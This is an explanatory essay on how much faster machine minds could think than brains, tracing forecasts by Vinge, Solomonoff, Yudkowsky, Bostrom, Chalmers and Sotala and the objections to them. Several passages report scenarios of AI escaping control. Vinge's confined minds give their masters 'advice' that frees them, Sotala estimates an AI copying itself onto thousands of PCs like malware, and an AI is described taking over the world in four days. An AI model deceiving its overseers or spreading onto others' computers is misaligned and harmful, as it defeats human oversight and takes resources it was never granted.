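# AI's Serial Speed Advantage: Early Forecasts and the Systems That Emerged

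## What does it mean for a machine to think faster than a person?

Computers carry out single operations far faster than brains do. Neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals, take a few thousandths of a second to fire an electrical pulse. Transistors, the tiny electrical switches in a computer chip, take billionths of a second to operate. The psychologist David Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, put the gap at a factor of a million. From the 1980s on, a number of writers expected machines of human-level intelligence to keep much of this advantage and think thousands or even millions of times faster than people. The AI systems that emerged run on chips that get most of their power from doing many things at once. How much faster they are than people depends largely on what "faster" means.

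### Latency, throughput and quality

*What is Performance?*, a set of University of Toronto course slides by Goel and Yuan, compares two airliners flying from Toronto to Paris. Concorde takes 4 hours and carries 132 passengers, while a Boeing 747 takes 8 hours and carries 470. Concorde suits a traveller in a hurry, but the 747 suits an airline with thousands of people to move, because it delivers about 287,000 passenger-miles per hour against Concorde's 178,000. Concorde has lower latency, the time one result takes to arrive, and the 747 has higher throughput, the total work done per unit of time across everything running at once.

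The same distinction applies to mental work. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to review a contract. A machine that reviews one in a minute gets through sixty an hour, and so does a data centre running sixty copies of a program that works at the lawyer's speed. The throughput is identical, but a client with a single urgent contract waits a minute for the fast machine and an hour for the data centre.

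A machine can also get more out of each step. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom calls the corresponding forms speed superintelligence, collective superintelligence (many smaller minds working together) and quality superintelligence. In practice, quality and speed are hard to distinguish by timing a task, because a mathematician who spots a short proof can finish before one who thinks faster but works through a longer proof.

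One very fast worker can do the jobs of many slow ones in turn, but many slow workers often cannot match a fast one. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. A group does bring more varied knowledge and approaches. The guide answers that one fast system could try varied approaches at different times, which is fair but assumes that the system has that variety to begin with.

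### Serial depth and the hundred-step rule

Adding workers speeds up some jobs but not others. Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about managing software projects, gives the example of pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Reaping wheat is the opposite case, since twice as many workers finish in half the time. Most office work falls somewhere between, partly because workers have to coordinate. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, *n* workers make n(n−1)/2 pairs, so a team of four has six pairs and a team of ten has forty-five.

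The relevant measure is serial depth, the number of steps in a computation that must happen one after another, however many operations each step runs in parallel. It can be small even when the total amount of work is huge. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million additions, but enough processors can finish in twenty steps by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on until one number remains. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives as examples cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update from their neighbours at every tick, and simulations of physical systems, where each state must be computed from the previous one.

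In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long paper on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argued that time, as an economic resource, is the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had finished discovering electricity. If people had talked to each other without a break for the last 150,000 years, at one utterance every five seconds, the conversation would now be about a trillion statements long. A single computer processor of 2013 could perform about a hundred trillion operations in sequence in one day. The comparison overstates the processor's advantage, because one operation might be a single multiplication, which Yudkowsky granted is a rather simple event, while one utterance might hold a whole idea.

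A brain can carry out very few steps in sequence each second. The standard statement of this limit is the hundred-step rule, which Yudkowsky credits to a 1982 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. A neuron fires around 100 times a second, and a firing that depends on another has to wait for it, so anything a brain does in a second takes a chain of roughly 100 steps at most. Feldman's *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986) reaches the figure from reaction times. Across a wide range of tasks, people react within a few hundred milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch.

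Feldman used the rule to argue that the brain must work by doing many things at once. People recognise things, retrieve memories and understand sentences in about a second, but a conventional program of the 1980s needed far more than 100 sequential steps to do anything similar. By Feldman's count, the brain has about 100 billion neurons with some 10,000 connections each, all of which can be active together.

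The rule limits only quick acts, since a person who thinks for an hour has room for 360,000 steps. The number also depends on what counts as a step. A teaching page from the University of Hong Kong makes this objection with the example of clicking "print", which looks like one step but requires the computer to print the first letter, the second letter and so on. Likewise, a neuron may combine thousands of incoming signals before it fires once, and a simple processor working alone would need thousands of operations to imitate that. The same page gives a neuron's rate as anywhere from 100 to 1,000 changes a second, so the limit is uncertain by a factor of ten. Even the higher figure is far below the billions of steps a chip takes each second.

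### What extra processors can and cannot do

Most real jobs have some parts that many processors can share and some that have to run in order. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, used this fact to argue for machines with one fast processor, against the trend toward connecting many. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in production were for managing data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but a fifth of the job would still run in order, so the whole job could never go more than five times faster. Cutting the share to a third of its original size, which he thought highly improbable, would raise the limit only to about seven times.

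Amdahl's paper contained no equations. The formula that now carries his name is short, and Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applied it to machine minds in this form:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here *f* is the fraction of the job that processors can share and *n* is the number of processors. If the whole job takes one unit of time on one processor, then on *n* processors the part that can't be shared still takes 1 − *f* and the rest takes *f*/*n*. The formula follows from adding these two times.

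Suppose a job takes one processor twenty hours, and 95% of the work can be divided among many processors. A thousand processors would finish that part in 68 seconds, but the remaining hour of work would still have to run on one processor, so the overall speedup would be about 19.6. Ten processors would give a speedup of 6.9 and a hundred would give 16.8, so the last nine hundred add less than three. Because of the hour that can't be divided, the speedup can't exceed 20 however many processors are used.

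John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from this. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of between 1,016 and 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three practical problems in engineering and fluid flow. He explained that people outside academic research rarely buy a bigger computer to run the same problem. They run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, and most of the added work can be split among the processors. He thought it was better to ask how much more a machine could do in the same time.

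If 5% of the running time is again serial and the other 95% is shared among a thousand processors, Gustafson's formula gives a scaled speedup of about 950. This is consistent with Amdahl's figure of 19.6, because Amdahl's formula measures how much sooner a fixed job finishes, while Gustafson's measures how much more work gets done in the same time. Someone waiting for the answer to one particular question benefits from Gustafson's speedup only if a larger version of the question is worth asking.

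Sotala suggested that extra parallel power could work like a larger working memory, letting a mind run more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision. That would improve the quality of its thinking or its throughput without increasing its serial speed.

### Chips, tokens and forward passes

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in every computer. A chip advances in ticks, and its clock rate is the number of ticks per second, a few billion for a modern CPU. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to programming its chips describes the CPU as built to run one sequence of operations as fast as possible, while supporting a few tens in parallel. A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of sequences at once, but each one more slowly. Engineers first made GPUs to draw 3D images, and AI now relies heavily on them.

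The AI systems in this comparison are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units loosely based on neurons and joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. The weights normally stay fixed when the model is in use. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the network's layers, and in ordinary generation each pass yields one new token.

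A model may process more text in a few months of training than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. That reflects the combined throughput of a great many chips, not how quickly the finished model can think through a problem.

### The speed ratio and the subjective year

The speed ratio is how many times faster than a person a system does the same mental work, measured in wall-clock time, the time that passes for an outside observer. If a person needs ten hours for a task and a machine does it equally well in one, the ratio for that task is 10. The ratio need not be the same for every task. Yudkowsky pointed out that even an AI that thought more slowly than a person overall should not be slower at arithmetic.

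The ratio also depends on both the speed of the machine's components and the number of steps in a row it needs to reach a thought. Suppose its components switch a million times faster than neurons. If it needs a thousand times as many steps as a person to reach the same thought, its speed ratio is 1,000, and if it needs a million times as many, it thinks at human speed.

A ratio becomes easier to picture when turned into subjective time, the time a person would need for the thinking a machine has done. (The term carries no claim that the machine experiences anything.) A subjective year takes a year of wall-clock time divided by the speed ratio:

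| Speed ratio | Wall-clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one wall-clock second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 | about 53 minutes | about 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | about 32 seconds | about 11.6 days |

Even a small speed advantage matters if it lasts. Sotala noted that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year.

Running more copies of a system does not have the same effect as running one copy faster. A thousand systems with a ratio of 1 do a thousand person-years of work in a year, but no single line of thought is more than a year long. If a problem takes ten years of steps that must be done in order, the thousand systems are no closer to finishing it than one would be.

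The right-hand column of the table shows what a fast mind would experience while waiting for something slower. At a ratio of a million, a person who pauses for one second before replying keeps the machine waiting for a week and a half of its own time. In a joking footnote, Yudkowsky has an AI that took over the world in four days complain of waiting twenty thousand subjective years for its mail-order proteins, which implies a speed ratio of about 1.8 million.

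## What did early forecasters expect from fast machine thought?

Between 1985 and 2014, several writers made three different claims about how fast machine minds could think. Some claimed only that physics allows minds far faster than brains. Others expected the first human-level AI systems to be that fast from the start or to become so soon afterward. A third group described a feedback loop in which fast minds would design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation even sooner.

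Accepting one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others. Physics might allow a mind a million times faster than a brain even if engineers need centuries to build one. Fast minds might also fail to speed up progress in computing, for instance because chip factories take as long to build as before.

### What physics allows

Yudkowsky (2008) made the physical claim most directly in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book about global catastrophes. The draft dates from August 2006, and Oxford University Press published the book two years later. The chapter compares the brain with physical limits. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second at most, which is half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off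 around 15,000 attojoules of heat (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule), while the theoretical minimum for an operation on one bit at room temperature is 0.003 attojoules.

Faster computing produces more heat, but each operation in a brain gives off about five million times the minimum possible. A machine that performed a million times as many operations per second, each at that minimum, would therefore run cooler than a brain. Yudkowsky concluded that a brain could run a million times faster without being smaller or colder and without any exotic form of computing. A thousand subjective years would then pass in eight and a half hours.

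He repeated the argument in December 2008 in the blog post *True Sources of Disagreement*. A commenter pointed out that the minimum applies only to irreversible operations, which discard information. Reversible operations can in principle give off almost no heat, so this correction leaves even more room for speed.

The argument is strong, but it doesn't include a date or a design. It shows that the brain is far from the limits, but not how close to them engineers can get. In the chapter, Yudkowsky supposed that an extremely fast mind existed and asked how it might act on a slow world, with molecular nanotechnology as his main example. He did not argue that the first AIs would run a million times faster than people.

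In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 a second (200 Hz) and the clock speed of microprocessors already on sale at about two billion ticks a second (2 GHz), which made the processors ten million times faster. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The ratio depends on which neurons one picks, and with Yudkowsky's figure of 1,000 firings a second it falls to two million.

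Bostrom repeated the hundred-step rule and added that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to parallelize. A mind that matched patterns as well as a brain and ran long sequences of steps as quickly as a computer could therefore do many mental tasks far more efficiently than a person.

He made a similar point about the speed of signals. If any two parts of a brain have to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain can't be much larger than a tenth of a cubic metre. An electronic one, with signals travelling at the speed of light, could be the size of a dwarf planet.

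Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) had already listed some of these advantages in *Intelligence Explosion*, a survey of the arguments that AI might rapidly outgrow human control. They wrote that a machine mind could gain greater serial depth, and that software can move to faster hardware while a brain can't. They were more cautious than Bostrom about the benefits. They wrote that longer sequences of steps might help with some mental tasks, and that the gain from faster hardware would also depend on the software's efficiency.

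Bostrom was much less confident about whole machines than about components. He wrote that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers, and that only the best supercomputers were reaching the range of plausible estimates for it. Because so many neurons work at once, a computer can barely match a brain even when its processor is ten million times faster than a neuron.

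### How fast the first machines would be

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it.

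Vinge assumed that researchers probably couldn't match human intelligence until they had hardware as powerful as a brain. He argued that the software would be tricky and would take many false starts, and that the hardware would keep improving in the meantime. By the time a machine "woke up", its hardware would therefore be substantially more powerful than a brain. For example, if computers matched the brain's power twenty years before anybody found the right program, and their power doubled every two years, the first such program would have about a thousand times the computing power it needed.

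Vinge also considered the opposite case, in which researchers build a human-level mind on weaker hardware and accept that it thinks slowly. He called this far-fetched.

Vinge's argument is weakest in its step from powerful hardware to fast thought, because a computer with a thousand times the necessary power might only be able to run a thousand minds at human speed. He did not discuss this possibility. He was also less sure of the hardware than his dates suggest. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never come if the minority was right.

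Some people hoped to keep a powerful AI safely locked up and examine its output before using it. In his paper, Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He used the ratio of a million as an illustration, not a forecast.

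Vernor Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He was more interested in "strong superhumanity", which takes more than a higher clock rate. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom also based his forecast on hardware. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computers, and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but like many forecasters he treated it as a doubling of processor speed. This hardly affects estimates of when computers will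 match a brain's total power, but it greatly affects estimates of how fast a mind will think, because chipmakers can use extra transistors to do more things at once rather than to do each thing faster.

Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, expected intelligent machines to use parallel hardware from the start. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he wrote that the serial computers of the day seemed to have less capacity than a brain, and that large parallel machines were "most certainly the least expensive way" to match it. He expected intelligent machines to take in information quickly from radar, radio, telephones and other sources at once, but he did not forecast that they would think thousands of times faster than people.

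### Solomonoff's growing community of researchers

Solomonoff forecast a feedback loop. He assumed that the price of computing halved every four years and that the rate of improvement depended on the number of computer scientists working on it. Once machines could do that work, money spent on computers would buy machines that worked as computer scientists. These machines would make computers cheaper, so the same money would buy even more of them.

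He wrote this as two equations. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

The first equation describes money turning into researchers. The second describes researchers making computing cheaper, and Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the price every four years. Differentiating the first equation and putting in the second gives d²c/dt² = A c (dc/dt). Integrating that from the starting point gives

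dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once *c* is large, the squared term dominates, so a community twice as big grows four times as fast. Such growth reaches infinity at a finite date, unlike exponential growth, in which a community twice as big grows only twice as fast.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he thought would match the whole computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars then and 100 million after forty years of falling prices. If somebody then spent ten million dollars a year (*R* = 0.1), the equations would reach infinity in about 11 years. Spending ten times as much would shorten that to about four and a half years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to more than 21.

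He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations no longer hold, and he thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same rate. He still considered a hundredfold growth in the research community very likely within those 11 years. To illustrate this growth, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear power and large computers all arriving in a single year.

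Solomonoff's equations describe a growing number of researchers and contain no term for thinking speed, though later writers have credited him with the argument that faster minds build faster computers. He came a little closer to that argument in an afterthought to his paper. There he suggested that one machine with many times a human's capacity would achieve more than the same capacity divided among separate scientists, because its parts could communicate much better.

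### Two years, one year, six months

In his 1996 online essay "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky linked the pace of computing progress to the thinking speed of those doing the work. The essay's opening, quoted in a 2005 blog post, *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, first states that computing speed doubles every two years, then changes this to every two years of work, and finally to every two *subjective* years of work. Subjective time is the same as calendar time while people design the chips, but once the designers are programs running on the chips, faster chips let them do two subjective years of work in less calendar time.

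Suppose AI researchers reach human equivalence and think at human speed. They take two years to double the speed of computers. They then move onto the new computers, where two subjective years of work take one calendar year, so the next doubling arrives after one year. The following ones take six months, three months and six weeks. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so it uses up half of the remaining time. The total gets arbitrarily close to four years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit within that time.

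| Doublings completed | Speed ratio | Subjective years worked | Calendar time left before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | about 6.5 weeks |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 20 | about 34 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 | about 2 minutes |

The researchers would notice no acceleration in their work. Each doubling would still take two years as they experience it, while the outside world would seem to slow down. The argument also works if the first AIs aren't fast, since they start at a speed ratio of 1.

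Yudkowsky stated this with great confidence. He calculated a date of 2021 from the computing speeds of the time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. In November 1996 the economist Robin Hanson quoted a shorter version on a mailing list for futurists, in which Yudkowsky wrote that researchers would not need to become smarter to outrun any task, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness and asked for a more detailed argument. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

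### The same loop as an equation

By 2008 Yudkowsky was using the loop only as a teaching example. His blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* explains the difference between a process that improves itself once and one that keeps feeding its gains back in. For example, someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest has a slightly higher income permanently, while someone who reinvests the interest gets exponential growth.

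Yudkowsky thought the chip industry was closer to the first case, even though its engineers used computers. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would go from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and to perhaps seventeen if they had computers from ten years in the future. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate modern chip designs on such old hardware. Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if the engineers were uploads, human minds copied from brains and run as software on the chips they designed.

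Let *s* be the speed of computers. In the ordinary world it grows exponentially with time, and with suitable units

s = e^t

Yudkowsky assumed that progress really depends on how much subjective time researchers have spent on the problem. Calling that total *y*, the rule becomes s = e^y. Researchers who run at speed *s* also live through *s* units of subjective time in each unit of calendar time, so dy/dt = s. Putting the two together gives

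dy/dt = e^y

To solve this, collect the *y* terms on one side, which gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where *C* is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

As *t* approaches *C*, the quantity in the brackets shrinks to zero and *y* goes to infinity. The speed of computers is e^y, or 1/(C − t), so it doubles each time the time left until *C* halves, as in the 1996 series.

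If speed doubles every two subjective years, the equation reaches infinity after about 2.9 calendar years, compared with four in the series. The equation gets there sooner because researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately, while in the series they move to faster chips only at the end of each doubling.

This loop has the same mathematical form as Solomonoff's. Differentiating the speed gives ds/dt = s², so computers that are twice as fast improve four times as fast. Solomonoff's squared term came from the number of researchers, and Yudkowsky's came from the speed of each one. Mathematically, either is enough to make growth reach infinity in a finite time.

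Yudkowsky listed most of what the derivation takes for granted:

- The researchers run on the chips they design, and so does everyone else in the economy, including the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories.
- The researchers' serial speed rises with each generation of chips. Yudkowsky recognised that chips might improve by becoming more parallel instead of faster in sequence. He supposed that this would still speed up the uploads, because brains are highly parallel and the uploads would not yet be running on fully parallel machines.
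- Sensors and robotic manipulators speed up in step with thought, so that experiments and factory work keep pace.
- Chip technology has not yet run into physical limits.

These forecasts depend on the assumption that researchers' subjective time, not calendar time, drives progress in chips. Yudkowsky pointed out that the historical record can't settle this. As long as all the researchers are human, the two kinds of time pass at the same rate, so Moore's law fits the data equally well whether it is stated in subjective or calendar time. He preferred the subjective version because thinking, experimenting and building cause the progress.

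He added that if sensors and manipulators were the bottleneck, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead of the chips'. If chip progress stalled for ten subjective years, growth would stop accelerating during that time. Outsiders might not wait long for acceleration to resume, though, because ten subjective years take about eight weeks at a speed ratio of 64.

If the uploaded researchers suddenly received chips from six doublings in the future, their whole civilisation would run 64 times faster as seen from outside. Yudkowsky meant the example to show only that faster chips would make an enormous difference in such a world. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and said it was unclear how a civilisation would come to be running on its own computers. He expected somebody to try to make the uploads more intelligent long before anything like it could happen.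 A model in which minds became faster but not smarter left out what he considered the difficult and interesting part of the problem.

### Faster minds and smarter minds

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the loop a "speed explosion". He credited the argument to Solomonoff and quoted Yudkowsky's series as a short statement of it. He discussed it alongside an older argument from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines. It could build one more intelligent than itself, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

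Chalmers pointed out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. A human-level mind could design faster and faster chips, and run on them, without becoming any more intelligent. Machines could also undergo an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, though perhaps a slow one, if each generation were more intelligent than the last but thought at the same speed and took just as long to design its successor.

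Gains in speed and intelligence work especially well together. Chalmers imagined machines that need two subjective years to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence on some suitable scale, as he supposed elsewhere in the paper, reaching it would take 49 generations. Those generations would take 98 years without any gain in speed, but less than four with speed doubling each time. In this example, the gains in speed account for nearly all of the suddenness, while the gains in intelligence make the result more than a large amount of human-level thought.

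Chalmers expected the laws of physics to stop both processes short of infinity. He thought human brains were probably far from those limits, so the arguments gave "some reason to think" that machines could go far beyond people in a relatively short time. This is much weaker than Yudkowsky's 1996 claim. Chalmers also did not expect hardware trends to show when AI would arrive, because he saw software as the main bottleneck. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

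His main argument for superintelligence rests on the idea that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and doesn't rely on a speed explosion. He discusses speed only when he asks how soon superintelligence would follow. He mentions as an "ancillary premise" that AI systems beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so each later step should take much less time than the step from humans to the first such system.

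## Who doubted the speed argument at the time, and why?

Most objections to the speed argument date from 1996 to 2013, years before anyone built a large language model. They came largely from people who expected machine intelligence but disagreed about what faster computers would do for it. Yudkowsky himself wrote the most detailed objection after changing his mind.

### Processors that wait for memory

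After Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's loop on the Extropians mailing list in November 1996, Michael Lorrey defended its starting point. He wrote that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every eighteen months, and that manufacturers timed new products by it. Eugene Leitl then replied, going through Yudkowsky's claims line by line. He answered "Not true" to the claim that computer power doubles every two years. He wrote that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units, was "rising hardly at all".

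A faster processor gains nothing while it waits for data. According to *Where will machine learning go after transformers on GPU* (2024), a history of machine-learning hardware, memory was faster than processors in the early days of computing. Processing power then doubled about every two years, while memory speed doubled only about every seven. At those rates, after fourteen years, processors are 128 times more powerful but memory is only four times faster. By about 1995, processors were often waiting for data.

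Leitl also complained that the tricks engineers used to hide the delay had made computers unpredictable. His home computer of two generations earlier had started in about a second, ready for him to write a program. His 1996 machine needed a lot of software before he could begin, though that difference is better evidence about software than about chips.

He expected progress to come in jumps. The next would begin when massively parallel machines became mainstream and end when chipmakers reached the limits of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Further progress would then have to wait for nanotechnology. He was too pessimistic about the short term, since the clock rates of ordinary processors rose more than tenfold over the next eight years. But he identified memory as the weak point and parallel machines as the way forward when Yudkowsky was treating computer power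 as a single quantity that doubled.

### Would more researchers mean faster chips?

In *Singularity*, another mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) called the loop the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Its premise seemed to be that hardware improves at a rate set by the amount of thinking that goes into it, but he couldn't tell whose thinking counted.

The model conflicts with history if all human thinking counts, because the population grew for a very long time while computer hardware did not improve at all. If only hardware researchers' thinking counts, chips should have doubled in power faster and faster as the field grew. Hanson believed they had not, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that crowds of people working on computers in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers next year would double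 the pace of progress.

These points count more against Solomonoff's loop, which grows by adding researchers, than against Yudkowsky's, in which the same researchers think faster. If a chip depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, a faster team would develop it sooner, but a bigger team might not. But Yudkowsky had made speed and team size easy to confuse, because the passage Hanson quoted added up the computing power of people and machines as if only the total mattered.

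On the same day, Damien Sullivan objected that part of the loop already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could have built current chips in two years without the earlier ones. The next step was for computers to come up with the ideas as well, but he saw no reason for that to make growth explosive instead of exponential. Yudkowsky's later distinction between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them partly answers this, because an engineer with a faster computer still thinks at human speed.

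Yudkowsky replied within hours that he had meant the passage as an introduction to positive feedback. He wrote that, as an actual scenario, it "does not describe a plausible situation". He said nothing justified assuming that eighteen-month doublings would continue forever, or that AIs would have the same abilities as human researchers and take the same subjective time. He still called it a "least-case argument" and expected real progress to be faster, because the passage left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence.

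Hanson answered that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, and that Yudkowsky had to defend it against those criticisms before using it as a lower bound. This seems right, because a forecast that leaves out everything that might speed up progress is cautious only if it also allows for whatever might slow it down. The scenario allowed no time for building factories or running experiments.

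Hanson wanted a technical analysis of the timing. Yudkowsky declined to give one, arguing that economists' equations had never predicted the course of history and that a graph of speed and intelligence would be "a statistical lie". He still kept his timetable, in which he thought he could produce a transhuman AI within five years, given computing power equal to a brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He now expected nanotechnology and smarter machines to make it that sudden, and used the series of doublings only as an illustration.

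Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed that a team build computer tools and use them to build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

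Hanson thought that Engelbart's tools had not made his team radically more productive, even at improving tools, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that the gains had fed back too weakly into Engelbart's engineering, and that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". The example shows that a loop of using tools to improve tools can seem powerful in theory and turn out weak in practice, but one team thinking at human speed can't show what faster minds would do.

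### A fast brain on ordinary chips

By 2010, some of the people who expected minds a million times faster than brains had accepted that the memory problem was real and concluded that such minds would need a different kind of chip.

A synapse both stores information and computes with it, so a brain can use nearly all of its memory at every step. An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart and has to move data between them. A good GPU of 2010 had roughly a billion bytes of memory and could read about 100 of them per clock cycle. At a billion cycles a second, reading the whole memory once took a hundredth of a second.

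If a brain's connections take up 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand of those GPUs could hold them and together read them all about 100 times a second. Neurons fire at about that rate, so this copy of a brain would think at roughly human speed, even though its chips' clocks run ten million times faster than neurons fire. Using more GPUs would shorten each reading but increase the amount of data sent between them.

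A chip laid out like a brain, storing and processing data at each artificial synapse, would avoid most of this. If it could update its connections a million times as often as a brain does, it could think a million times faster. Enthusiasts hoped to build such chips from memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on how much current has passed through them. Hewlett-Packard expected to sell dense memristor memory by 2013, but the technology stayed mostly in the laboratory.

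Even a brain-like chip would have to send signals between distant regions. The long fibres in a brain carry perhaps 100 billion bits a second, so running a million times faster would mean carrying 100 million billion bits a second. One estimate put the limit at 100 to 1,000 times human speed with the best connections available in 2010. The first systems might run at between human speed and a few dozen times faster.

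A mind with a speed ratio of a million would find its own computers very slow. A workstation running at a billion cycles a second would seem to run at a thousand, and a program that compiled in half a minute would seem to take a year. This is a problem for the speed explosion, because chip designers rely heavily on simulation. Copying itself onto other people's machines would not help much either, since it would need thousands of GPUs to run one more copy at human speed. It would do better with text, finishing a book about every thirty seconds at a rate of one per subjective year.

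### Wider thought instead of faster thought

Sotala raised a related doubt in 2012 without assuming that AI would copy the brain. He noted that recent gains in computing power had been increasingly parallel. If that trend continued, a computer with several orders of magnitude more total power than a brain might think only modestly faster, because Amdahl's law limits how much parallel hardware can speed up a task.

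He thought the extra power would be useful. The brain is massively parallel, so at least some of the algorithms behind general intelligence must be too. He pointed to studies in which brain size correlated with intelligence among rats, among people and across species, and took them as a sign that more parallel power could make a mind more intelligent. These correlations are suggestive at best, since larger brains may also differ from smaller ones in other ways.

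Extra hardware could also run more copies of a mind, which would greatly increase throughput without increasing serial speed. Sotala estimated that one digital mind could make about 12,000 copies of itself by taking over personal computers as effectively as the best malware of the day. He assumed that these computers would be a hundred times more powerful than those of 2012 and that a mind would need ten trillion operations a second.

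### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Yudkowsky began asking at seventeen what would happen once computers did the research. By 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role. He still thought computers' serial depth was enormously valuable, and pointed out that no factory could make a product that needed even a million manufacturing steps in a row.

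He also cited Intel, which had not hired twice as many researchers to release new chips twice as fast, though he thought it could have. He inferred that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to build on others it had yet to make. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested instead that Intel was waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

Hanson had used much the same observation against the loop in 1998. If extra people don't speed up chip design, perhaps thinking isn't what limits it. Or perhaps the thinking has to happen in order, in which case faster thinkers would help where more thinkers don't. Intel's hiring is consistent with both explanations.

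Yudkowsky thought gains in hardware speed were unlikely to be "a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion". Intel had kept building new factories, yet the serial speed of its chips had risen little since 2004. A new generation of chips also took so long to produce that he expected an AI to try almost anything else first, such as spreading onto existing computers or improving its own algorithms.

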